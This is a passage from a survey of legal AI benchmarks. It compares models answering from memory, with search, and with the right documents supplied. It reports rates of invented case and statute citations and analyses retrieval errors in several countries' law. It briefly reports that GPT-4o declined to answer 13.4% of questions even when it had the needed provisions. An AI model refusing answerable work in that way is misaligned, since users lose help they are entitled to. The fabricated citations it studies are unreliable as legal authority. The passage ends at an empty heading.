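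Court decisions appear to be harder for AI models to remember than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), three older models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) wrote 189 answers to 21 essay questions. A law graduate checked every reference to a law or precedent and marked it false if its name or number was wrong or if the answer misquoted it. Of the 441 references to precedents, 66.9% were false, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 references to laws.

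Those figures aren't purely closed-book, because in one of the three versions of the test the prompt supplied the relevant statutes. In the combined counts for the three models, 29% of references were false when the models had only the question, 24% when they also had sample answers, and 15% when they had the statutes as well. GPT-4o barely improved with the statutes, while Claude 3 Opus went from 17.6% to 5.1%.

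A low error rate can also mean that a model cites very little. When the prompt contained only the question, 12 of GPT-4o's 103 references were false, compared with 236 of o3's 681. Yet the law professors who marked the answers gave o3 an average of 29.8 points out of 100 and GPT-4o 16.2.

### Invented cases in drafted documents

Court documents, unlike most exam questions, require a long list of authorities. Liu and colleagues collected real filings that contained invented cases and wrote 92 prompts that might have produced those filings. Each prompt describes a dispute and asks for a document that cites relevant cases, without supplying any. The team gave the prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, each of which had been the default for free users. The researchers then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial database.

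In the experiment, a citation counted as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its place in the law reports. One document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at a volume and page where the reports contain *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The fabrication rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The main account of the experiment doesn't mention web search, so these are closed-book rates only if the models had no access to it.

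Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives each document more chances to contain a fabricated one. If errors were independent, about 12% of documents with ten citations and about 22% of those with twenty would contain at least one fabricated case at GPT-4o's best rate. At GPT-5.1's rate, 49% of documents with ten citations would contain one. Errors probably cluster in some documents, so the real shares may be lower.

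The cases were also less famous. Other courts had cited GPT-3.5's typical case more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for the typical case from one of the GPT-4o models. Obscurity alone can't explain why the fabrication rate later rose, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rate. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause. They tested one company's models with prompts based on known failures, so their results don't give a fabrication rate for legal drafting in general. The results also don't count misdescriptions of real cases, which may be more common than fabrications if the Colombian results for statutes apply to case law.

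### Training more law into the weights

Lin and colleagues used a method called Active Reading to teach a model obscure facts. The model first proposes ways to study a document, such as paraphrasing it, writing quiz questions or putting its events on a timeline, and then writes new training text in each of these ways. For the set of obscure questions, this produced about four billion words from a small part of Wikipedia.

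The trained model only matched the score the original model got with the documents in its prompt, and a larger model with the documents scored 91%. When Lin and colleagues extended the method to all of Wikipedia, with a trillion tokens of generated text, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a broader set of obscure questions rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than some models many times its size. They did not test a working search system, and they accept that their method probably still falls well short of retrieval.

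Chang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *PL-CA*, tried a related idea on Chinese law. They had an AI model rewrite 1,990 annotated court cases in several ways, then used the results to train Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains only small sets of added numbers that adjust the original weights. In one test, the model had to name the statute articles that applied to a new case. They scored its answers with F1, which combines the share of the articles it named that were correct with the share of the correct articles that it named. The trained model scored 24.0 out of 100, compared with 16.6 for the original model with ordinary retrieval and 12.7 for the original model alone.

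But PL-CA still uses a search engine. For each new case, it retrieves the most similar past case and the statutes from the five most similar ones, then trains the model on this material before it answers. When Chang and colleagues tested the two kinds of training separately, training on the retrieved material scored 29.5, while training on about 600 cases chosen in advance scored 16.5, almost the same as ordinary retrieval.

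Ordinary retrieval was also a weak baseline in this experiment, because the best search method found only 11.6% of the needed articles in its top 100 results. With a smaller model of 1.8 billion parameters, ordinary retrieval scored higher than PL-CA on statutes, 10.5 to 7.6. The study suggests that training on retrieved text can sometimes work better than putting it in the prompt, at least for one small model, but it gives little reason to think that training could replace the search.

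Each time a legislature amends a statute, the developer also has to retrain the model and make sure it no longer gives the old rule.

### What closed-book tests can't measure

A closed-book test doesn't let the model search, so the score doesn't measure whether it would know when to look something up, which words to search for, or when to stop. Two models might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly from memory. With a search tool, one might look up the answers to the 20 questions it missed, while the other might still answer those questions confidently from memory.

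A closed-book test also doesn't require the model to choose between sources. Dahl and colleagues asked models to recall when the Supreme Court overruled a case, which is a different task from noticing that one of ten search results is a repealed version of the statute, or that another comes from the wrong state.

Closed-book tests also don't measure how well a model reads a document it is given. Almost every model got the Colombian questions about an administrative resolution wrong. One of these models might have answered easily with the resolution in its prompt, while another might have missed an exception near the end, but both would get the same closed-book score.

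Testers can still check whether a remembered citation supports the claim, as Manrique and colleagues did. This measures whether the model remembers which article contains which rule, but not whether a model given the article would report the text accurately and cite the passage it used. A product can fail at that even when it links to a real decision, as Lexis+ AI did when it applied the overruled abortion test.

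## The same legal questions with and without documents

To find out how well a model searches and reads, researchers have to ask it the same questions again with documents. The search gain is the open-book score minus the closed-book score, which shows how much searching adds to memory. The remaining gap is the gold-context score minus the open-book score, an estimate of how much a perfect search would still add.

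Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested 33 models on Thai law under all three conditions. One of them was Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from Meta. It scored 3.35 out of 10 from memory, 4.93 when it could search the statutes, and 5.83 when the researchers gave it the sections the court had relied on. So:

search gain = 4.93 − 3.35 = 1.58

remaining gap = 5.83 − 4.93 = 0.90

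Giving this model the court's sections raised its score by 2.48 points, to 5.83 out of 10. When it searched for itself, it gained 64% as much. Better searching for the same sections can't add the remaining 4.17 points, because the model already had those sections when it scored 5.83.

In the retrieval formula, the remaining gap is (1 − r) × (a1 − a0). It can be small because the search found almost everything (r is close to 1) or because having the right documents barely improves the model's answers (a1 is close to a0).

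### American research questions

Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions in Legal Research Bench, and each question took about four hours of their time. Drozdov and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Vals AI, used new fact patterns to make it harder for models to answer by recalling a published case. In one question, a Virginia freight company has leased two refrigerated trailers that have both broken down, and the manufacturer that gave the warranty has gone bankrupt. Under the lease, the payments are "absolute and unconditional". The company wants to know whether it can stop paying and whether the leasing firm is responsible for the defects.

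Each question has nine grading criteria on average, such as stating the central conclusion or citing a particular statute. An answer passes only if it meets all of them and every link it cites is valid and leads to the authority named. Drozdov and colleagues also report partial credit, the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. GPT-5.4 grades the answers. On a sample of 341 criteria, it matched the majority view of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time.

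All 13 models answered every question twice, once with the search tools and once in a single response without them.

| Model | All-pass, no tools | All-pass, tools | Partial credit, no tools | Partial credit, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4% | 31.2% | 50.3% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
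| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 48.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Every model did better with tools, and the weakest model with tools beat the strongest one without them. On average, search raised the all-pass score by 22.5 points and the partial-credit score by 25.6 points.

From memory, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63.0% of the available credit but gave a complete answer to only 8.7% of the questions. Most of this difference arises because a complete answer must meet every criterion. If a model met each of nine criteria independently 63.0% of the time, it would meet all nine only 1.6% of the time. At 85.4% per criterion, it would meet all nine 24% of the time, about fifteen times as often. The actual rates of complete answers are higher because a model that meets one criterion on an easy question tends to meet the others too. Still, a moderate improvement in each part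 of an answer can multiply the number of complete answers.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models without tools. They can't check that a link works, and one bad link fails the whole answer. With tools, 4.3% of answers met every criterion and failed only on their sources, and the share may be much higher without tools. But the link check can't explain the fall in partial credit, which counts only the criteria. The models without tools also had to answer in one response, while the others took 12 to 100 turns and could correct themselves. A better control would remove the tools but allow unlimited turns and skip the link check.

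Closed-book results were a rough guide to which models would do best with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked fourth without tools and tenth with them. It gave about 27 complete answers from memory, compared with 14 from GLM-5.2. With tools, it gave about 86, compared with 129 from GLM-5.2. The rank correlation between the two all-pass scores across the 13 models is about 0.64, calculated from the published figures. Some of the changes in rank are probably due to chance, because most of the closed-book ranks depend on a dozen or so questions.

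Heavy tool use didn't guarantee a good answer. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion, but it failed because it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one criterion. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the credit. The five models that passed made 37 to 45 calls.

Legal Research Bench has no gold-context test, in which models are given the right documents, so the gap that would remain with those documents is unknown. The failures suggest that finding the documents is only part of the problem. With tools, models gave complete answers to 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the number of criteria and sources.

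Newer models do better. On the live leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain, Gemini 4 Carbon led on 5 November 2026 with an all-pass score of 55.77%, and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 55.29%. Muse Spark took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06. These percentages are consistent with scoring on the 208 questions that Vals AI reserves for testing, so they aren't directly comparable with results on all 413.

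### Thai court cases

Akarajaradwong and colleagues took their questions from decisions of Thailand's Supreme Court, Constitutional Court and Supreme Administrative Court. AI models selected the decisions and extracted the facts, questions and answers, and human annotators checked each case against the original ruling. The leaderboard uses 500 unpublished cases, spread evenly over 17 areas of law. Three AI graders mark each answer from 0 to 10 under the Thai Bar Council's rules for exam essays, and the median is the final score. An answer that reaches the wrong result can't score more than 4, however good its reasoning.

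In the open-book test, the model gets a tool that returns ten statute sections per query from the law in force on the date of the decision. The model decides whether and how often to use the tool. In the table, the gain and the gap are differences between the published scores.

| Model | Searches per case | Closed-book | Open-book | Search gain | Gold-context | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
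| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 0.38 | 8.04 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 19.1 | 6.64 | 7.68 | 1.04 | 7.62 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.9 | 3.79 | 6.39 | 2.60 | 6.38 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.79 | 5.97 | 1.18 | 6.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 17.6 | 3.18 | 5.48 | 2.30 | 6.04 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1.2 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 0.24 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| Pathumma 8B Think | 2.8 | 1.71 | 1.46 | −0.25 | 2.70 | 1.24 |
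| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 0.0 | 1.18 | 0.87 | −0.31 | 1.92 | 1.05 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open-weight model did with the search tool. Even the court's own sections raised its score by only 0.64. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored far lower on Thai law from memory but made up most of the difference with the search tool.

With the tool, 27 of the 33 models scored higher and six scored lower. Four of the six never used it, and a fifth used it on about one case in three. The sixth, Pathumma, searched almost three times per case but couldn't use what it found. For a model that never searches, the tool only makes the prompt longer. The losses were small, at 0.08 to 0.31 points.

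The closed-book ranking predicted the open-book ranking much better than it did in Legal Research Bench. The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.95. It is this high partly because the 33 models range from small ones with almost no knowledge of Thai law to the strongest available, so their order is hard to change. Between models of similar strength, the order sometimes reversed with search. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a full point higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from memory but 0.42 lower with search. Gemma 4 26B-A4B was slightly ahead of Qwen3.8 27B from memory but 1.8 points behind it with search. Gemma searched about once per case, and Qwen searched almost 18 times.

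The open-weight models that searched the most also gained the most, but this pattern doesn't hold for the strongest proprietary models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.28 with about six searches per case, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 7.53 with 45.

Two models did slightly better with their own searches than when given the sections the court relied on, so the gold-context score isn't a strict upper limit. Both differences are small and could be chance, since these models answered each question only once. An agent can also find useful provisions that the court didn't rely on. With search, the proprietary models cited 69% to 88% of the court's sections, but only 36% to 61% of their citations were to those sections. The extra citations did little harm, and most were to other sections of the same acts.

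The decisions behind the closed-book test are public, so a model may have read them during training even though the researchers keep their test questions private. That would raise its closed-book score and make the gain from search look smaller than it would be on a new dispute.

### Invented sections of Thai law

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also checked whether the sections that models cited exist. From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2%. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, invented 53.0%. Across all 33 models, about four in five invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

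Searching removed most of these errors. The share of invented citations fell to 6.7% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and from 44.3% to 0.5% for the related Nemotron 3 Nano. OpenThaiGPT 8B never searched, and 23.8% of its citations were invented in both conditions.

The check doesn't catch misgrounded citations, and even Fable 5.1 scored only 7.40 out of 10 from memory. The results cover only statute sections, so they don't show whether the models would be as reliable on little-known court decisions.

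### What extra legal training added

Several developers, in Thailand and elsewhere, have further trained open-weight models on Thai or legal text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared nine such models with the original models or, where the original couldn't be tested, with a closely related model. The table shows the change in score for the five largest of the nine.

| Further-trained model | Starting model | Closed-book | Open-book | Gold-context | Searches per case |
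|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.17 | +0.63 | +0.59 | 10.3 → 16.1 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | +0.51 | +0.83 | +0.82 | 2.9 → 4.7 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.00 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 17.6 → 16.6 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.86 | 2.9 → 0.0 |

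A closed-book test would have missed how legal training changed two of these models. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal would have looked slightly worse, although it had become better at searching and at applying the sections it read. The test would also have shown almost no change in OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which had stopped searching altogether.

Of the four smaller, eight-billion-parameter models, two gained about half a point when answering from memory and two gained nothing. None of the four searched much, so their open-book scores changed by amounts similar to their scores from memory. Every model ran with its default settings and the same prompt, and some of the further-trained ones might do better with the prompts their developers intended.

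Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research products, trained Qwen3.5-397B further, and *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports uneven gains. The new model scored 85.7% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model works through a set of documents for a client, up from 70.6% for the original. On LegalBench, a collection of short legal tasks, its score rose from 78.8% to 82.3%. But its score for long legal research reports rose by only 1.6 points, so the gains from this kind of training don't all go to tasks that use documents. Neither benchmark isolates memory, and the company tested its own model.

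### German exam essays

The cases in GPBam require a full legal opinion. The facts average 924 words, while the reference solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 different provisions. Al Zubaer and colleagues had three AI models grade each essay against the reference solution from 0 to 100. No human examiner has marked the essays, so the scores reflect the models' ratings of how closely each essay matches the solution.

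Without documents, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.1. The other 30 models scored 43.8 or less. In a separate test, the researchers named 100 provisions that the solutions often cite and asked the models to recite them. Models that recited better also wrote better essays. The correlation was 0.92, as mentioned earlier, and was still 0.75 after the researchers controlled for a general measure of model ability.

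If weak memory of the statutes had held the other models back, giving them the text should have raised their scores a great deal. Al Zubaer and colleagues tried this with seven models, leaving out the top two because of cost. They compared eight ways of finding provisions, plus a gold-context condition that supplied the provisions cited in the solution. The third column below shows the basic pipeline described earlier, which supplies ten passages.

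| Model | No documents | Basic search | Best of eight methods | Gold-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.8 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

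Basic search lowered the scores of four of the seven models. The largest gain from any search method was 4.1 points, and three models didn't improve significantly with any of them. Even these figures overstate the benefit of search, because the "best of eight" column shows each model's best method, chosen after the results were in.

Poor retrieval is part of the explanation. The basic pipeline found only 3.5% of the provisions cited in the solutions. Since an average solution cites 52 provisions, ten passages could hold at most about 19% of them. The most successful method supplied fifty passages and found 23.9%. Exam facts also raise legal concepts that statutes rarely name. In the researchers' collections, terms for such concepts appear in 0.39% of statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions.

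Memory also helped with the search. In one method, a model predicted from memory which provisions were relevant, and the system looked them up directly. This method found 9.0% of the cited provisions, more than twice as many as the basic pipeline, though it did worse on state law. Remembering which provision governs an issue can therefore make its text easier to find, so a closed-book test measures an ability that remains useful when documents are available.

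The gold-context results show that better retrieval alone wouldn't have closed the gap. With 91% of the cited provisions in the prompt, scores rose by 2.2 to 5.9 points, and none of the seven models cited even half of the provisions in the solution. The two weakest models gained less than average, so supplying the law did not bring their scores closer to the others'.

Since the instructions also changed when documents were present, Al Zubaer and colleagues tested three of the models with the retrieval prompt and the names of the cited provisions, but without their text. Scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, compared with gains of 4.1 to 5.9 points when the same models had the text. So the new instructions probably account for little of the gold-context gain. They could matter more for the search results, where many of the differences are only a point or two.

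### Bar exam and housing questions

An earlier American study, *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025), also found that better retrieval doesn't always produce better answers. It introduced two sets of questions, with a record of the passages needed to answer them. Bar Exam QA has about 3,000 multiple-choice questions and roughly 857,000 passages to search. Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law across the United States and about 1.8 million statutes to search.

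Al Zubaer and colleagues report that several search methods found more of the right passages when a model first expanded the question through structured legal reasoning, but the answers didn't consistently become more accurate. The answer format may hide some of the benefit, because a model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing and can reach the correct option without the relevant statute. The scoring also doesn't count whether the model gives the user a source.

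### Why the gains differ so much

Both the Thai and the German tests included DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Supplying the gold-context sections raised DeepSeek's Thai score from 3.92 to 6.19 out of 10, an increase of 58%, while supplying the cited provisions raised its German score by 9%. For Gemma, the increases were 41% and 16%. The two marking scales aren't equivalent, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But since the models are the same, the difference between the Thai and German gains probably comes mostly from the tasks and the marking.

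A Thai case relies on five or six statute citations on average, and the questions are about how the court ruled on particular points. A German essay requires identifying dozens of issues, putting them in order and arguing each one, and the text of a statute contains few of those arguments. For simpler tasks, the document can contain the whole answer, as it did for Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's list questions.

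The type of law matters too. The American questions may depend on state statutes, federal regulations and court decisions, and a complete answer often needs several of these. Many of those authorities are probably rare in training text, as the theory of rare facts would suggest. The Thai test and seven of the eight German search methods supplied only legislation. The eighth supplied headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions, and didn't significantly improve scores. The German essays also draw on legal doctrine, most of which the models had to supply from memory.

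Marking rules widen the differences further. Legal Research Bench fails an answer that lacks a required authority or contains a bad link, so an answer from memory can state most of the law correctly and still score nothing. The Thai graders give marks for the result and the reasoning as well as for citations. With search, differences in citations explained only 13% of the variation between a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8's closed-book performance on the American questions can be seen as very poor (8.7%) or fairly good (63.0%), depending on which approach to marking is closer to what the user needs.

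The American and Thai tests also used retrieval agents, while the German test, GPBam, gave each model a fixed set of passages. In a test of 13 open-weight models on the full set of Thai cases, searches found the court's sections only 48% of the time, but a model could search again with different words. Models in the German test couldn't. Being able to search again could explain much of the difference in search gain, though none of the three experiments ran an agent and a fixed pipeline on the same questions. It can't explain the small gold-context gains in the German test, where the models didn't have to search.

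Stronger models gained the most from search on the American questions, probably because they had more room to improve there, and often gained the least on the Thai ones. All 13 models started below 9% on the American all-pass score, and the stronger ones made better use of the tools. On the Thai cases, the strongest models already scored close to what they could achieve with the court's sections provided. The German results don't show which pattern the best models would follow, because neither Claude Opus 5 nor Gemini 3.7 Flash took the test with documents.

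## Where retrieval systems go wrong

The gap between an open-book score and a gold-context score doesn't show what the search got wrong or what the model did with the results. To find that out, researchers test the search by itself, swap one component at a time, or check answers claim by claim.

### The search returns the wrong text

LegalBench-RAG, a benchmark that Nicholas Pipitone and Ghita Houir Alami published in 2024, tests only the search. It has 6,858 questions about 714 documents, which are commercial contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. For each question, it marks the exact text that answers it. Recall is the share of that text that the search returns, and precision is the share of the returned text that belongs to the answer. No model writes an answer, so a model's memory can't affect the score.

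In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) used this benchmark to check whether the retrieved passages come from the right document at all. They split the documents into 500-character passages and ran a standard search. For questions about non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents, more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document. These agreements share most of their wording and differ mainly in names and dates, and a 500-character passage from the middle of one often contains neither.

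The 95% is a share of passages, not of questions that failed. A search that returns ten passages may still give the model what it needs if only one is right. But if fewer than 5% of all passages returned are from the right agreement, at most half of these searches can include even one.

Reuter and colleagues had a model summarise each document in about 150 characters and put the summary at the start of every passage from it. The system then retrieved far fewer passages from the wrong documents, for much the same reason that labelling the Arden and Belmar statutes with their states would help. Generic summaries worked better than ones that followed legal experts' advice on which features set such documents apart.

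A search can also fail because the answer doesn't resemble the question. *Beyond Case Law* introduced SearchFireSafety, a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law, where an act sets out a principle and leaves the details to decrees, rules and technical standards. One real question was whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area when deciding if a storey is "windowless", which affects the fire equipment it needs. The decree that defines a windowless floor matches the question well, but it refers to a building decree for how to measure floor area, and that second provision has little in common with the question. Following cross-references raised the share of relevant provisions in the top ten results from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with a stronger one. The researchers also had to keep out standards that a 2022 reform had replaced, because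 commercial search engines often still ranked them first.

Whether keyword or embedding search works better depends on the collection. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Canadian court decisions. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) used the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows how much of the needed material was in the top ten results.

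| Collection | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Korean fire-safety law | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| Canadian court decisions | 19.3% | 44.9% |
| Abu Dhabi financial rulebooks | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| GDPR | 82–86% | 65–67% |

The last row gives the share of the reference answer's claims that the results support, while the others count documents or passages. GPT-4 wrote the GDPR questions from the text of the regulation, so they probably reuse many of its words, which helps a keyword search. Half of the Canadian questions are written as if by people without legal training, and some of those read like text messages.

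Training on legal text doesn't automatically make a good search model. Deußer and colleagues started with LegalBERT, which had learned legal vocabulary but not how to match questions with passages. It found 25.6% of the needed passages. After two rounds of training on matching, and with keyword scores added, it found 77.4%.

Even a good embedding search can confuse cases that have similar facts but raise different legal issues. One Canadian question came from someone whose former partner kept entering their house after being told to leave. Two of the systems returned a decision about police officers who had entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both involve an unwelcome entry into a home, but the decision concerns the rights of the accused, while the person asking is the victim.

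Retrieval scores can also be too low. Zhao and colleagues asked legal experts to judge the search results for 30 of the questions and found that many of the documents counted as errors were relevant. A lawyer rarely needs every relevant case to answer a question, so a search that misses half the cases on the list may still find enough.

### Separating search errors from the model's errors

Researchers can test several search systems with several language models to see how much each contributes to errors. Butler and Butler did this in *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), using three embedding models for the search and two language models. They split the Criminal Charge Book, a standard reference work on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, into 4,876 passages and wrote 100 questions. Each question requires one particular passage, and they worded it to share as few words with that passage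 as possible. All six combinations answered every question, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

| Embedding model | Needed passage found | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

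Butler and Butler then sorted the failures in a fixed order. An answer that the retrieved passages don't support counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. A wrong answer that the passages do support counts as a retrieval error if the needed passage is missing, and as a reasoning error if it was retrieved.

Replacing the best embedding model with the second best lowered average correctness by 17.5 points, while replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered it by 1.6 points. Butler and Butler conclude that performance depends mainly on retrieval, which also limits how high it can go.

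The first conclusion depends on which models were tested. The embedding models differed a great deal, while both language models were among the strongest of their time. An experiment with similar embedding models and one weak language model could have shown the opposite. The search's success rate also isn't a strict ceiling on the share of correct answers. With Text Embedding 3 Large, the search found the needed passage for 52% of the questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% correctly. Since the retrieved passages supported 96% of its answers, other passages must often have contained enough to answer the question.

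The fixed order also makes some search failures look like model errors. GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers to 3% of questions with the best search and to 18% with Gemini Embedding 001. All of these count as hallucinations, although only the search had changed. Butler and Butler recognise this effect and suggest that models invent more when the passages they receive look irrelevant.

They also have a commercial interest in the result, because they work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder. They published their data and code, so others can repeat the test. The Canadian benchmark is a partial check because it includes two of the same embedding models. When each ran without extra steps, Gemini Embedding 001 found more of the listed decisions than Kanon 2 at all three passage lengths that Zhao and colleagues tried with both. At the longest, it found 41.3%, compared with 35.2% for Kanon 2. Google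 and Isaacus both gave Zhao and colleagues free credits. Canadian judgments are very different from a Victorian reference book, so Kanon 2 may well be the best choice for the Victorian questions. But its 33-point lead over Gemini Embedding 001 on those questions doesn't carry over to other collections.

### Part of the law is missing

SearchFireSafety includes 876 questions that people sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o answered 24.50% of them acceptably from memory, 44.02% when given the top five search results, and 58.97% when given the provisions the agency's answer relied on. Searching therefore raised the share of acceptable answers by 19.5 points, and a perfect search would have raised it by another 15.

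That 15-point loss could have come from the absence of some needed provisions or from the irrelevant ones that took their place. The experiment changes both at once, but missing text probably caused much of the loss, since the same search finds only 54% of the relevant provisions even in its top ten results. The grader, also GPT-4o, was stricter than human reviewers, accepting 62% of the answers in a sample where they accepted 72%.

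A second part of the benchmark tests how models answer when relevant text is missing. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions, and the researchers kept 3,395 that nobody could answer from the first provision alone. Models answered with neither provision, with both, and with only the first. When models had only the first, the researchers told them to rely on the text and to choose "cannot be determined" if it didn't contain the answer.

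| Model | Correct, no text | Correct, both provisions | Declined, second provision missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |

When given both provisions, Qwen3-32B did slightly better than GPT-4o. When one was missing, Qwen3-32B still answered 45.6% of the time, compared with 27.9% for GPT-4o. A gold-context test would not have shown this difference because it always supplies both provisions. But GPT-4o declined to answer 13.4% of the questions even when it had both provisions.

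An answer that counts as wrong because a provision is missing may still state the law correctly. GPT-4o could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly from memory, so some of the answers in its 27.9% were probably right but not supported by the documents. The test measures whether a model detects that its documents are incomplete, which matters most when its memory is unreliable.

The researchers also trained both Qwen models further on legal text. The models then scored higher when given either no text or both provisions, but they less often declined to answer when a provision was missing. The added legal knowledge seems to have made them more likely to answer without support.

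### The model misreports the right cases

For the Canadian benchmark, an AI model wrote 532 questions based on real court decisions. Law students and a paralegal then searched for relevant cases and edited AI-drafted answers based on them. Three fairly small models answered the same questions, once with passages from the cases the students and paralegal had chosen and once with search results. Zhao and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check them.

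When models were given the experts' cases, 58–63% of a model's claims matched something in the expert's answer, compared with 42–49% when they were given search results. The share of claims that the supplied documents supported fell much less, from 75–80% to 71–77%. So when the search found different cases, the models still mostly reported what those cases said, but answered a somewhat different question.

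A claim can be true even if the expert's answer doesn't include it. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 such claims from Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote by far the longest answers. Twenty were too detailed or beside the point, and only two were hallucinations.

They also examined 50 claims that the automatic check had found unsupported by the documents, 25 each from Gemma and Gemini. About 58% of Gemma's were real errors, and 40% of Gemini's were. The rest were mostly introductions or summaries that no single passage supports. From these samples, Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinated. The lower figure assumes that about 40% of unsupported claims are real errors, and the upper figure counts every unsupported claim from the worst system as an error. Because the samples are so small, the true rate could be anywhere in that range.

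Gemma made its errors with the experts' cases in the prompt, so the search can't have caused them. In one answer, it presented the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as the binding majority view. In another, it applied the test for litigation privilege, which protects documents prepared for a lawsuit, to solicitor-client privilege, which protects legal advice. Both tests appear in the same decision. It also changed "shall not" to "may not".

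### One unsupported claim can spoil a long answer

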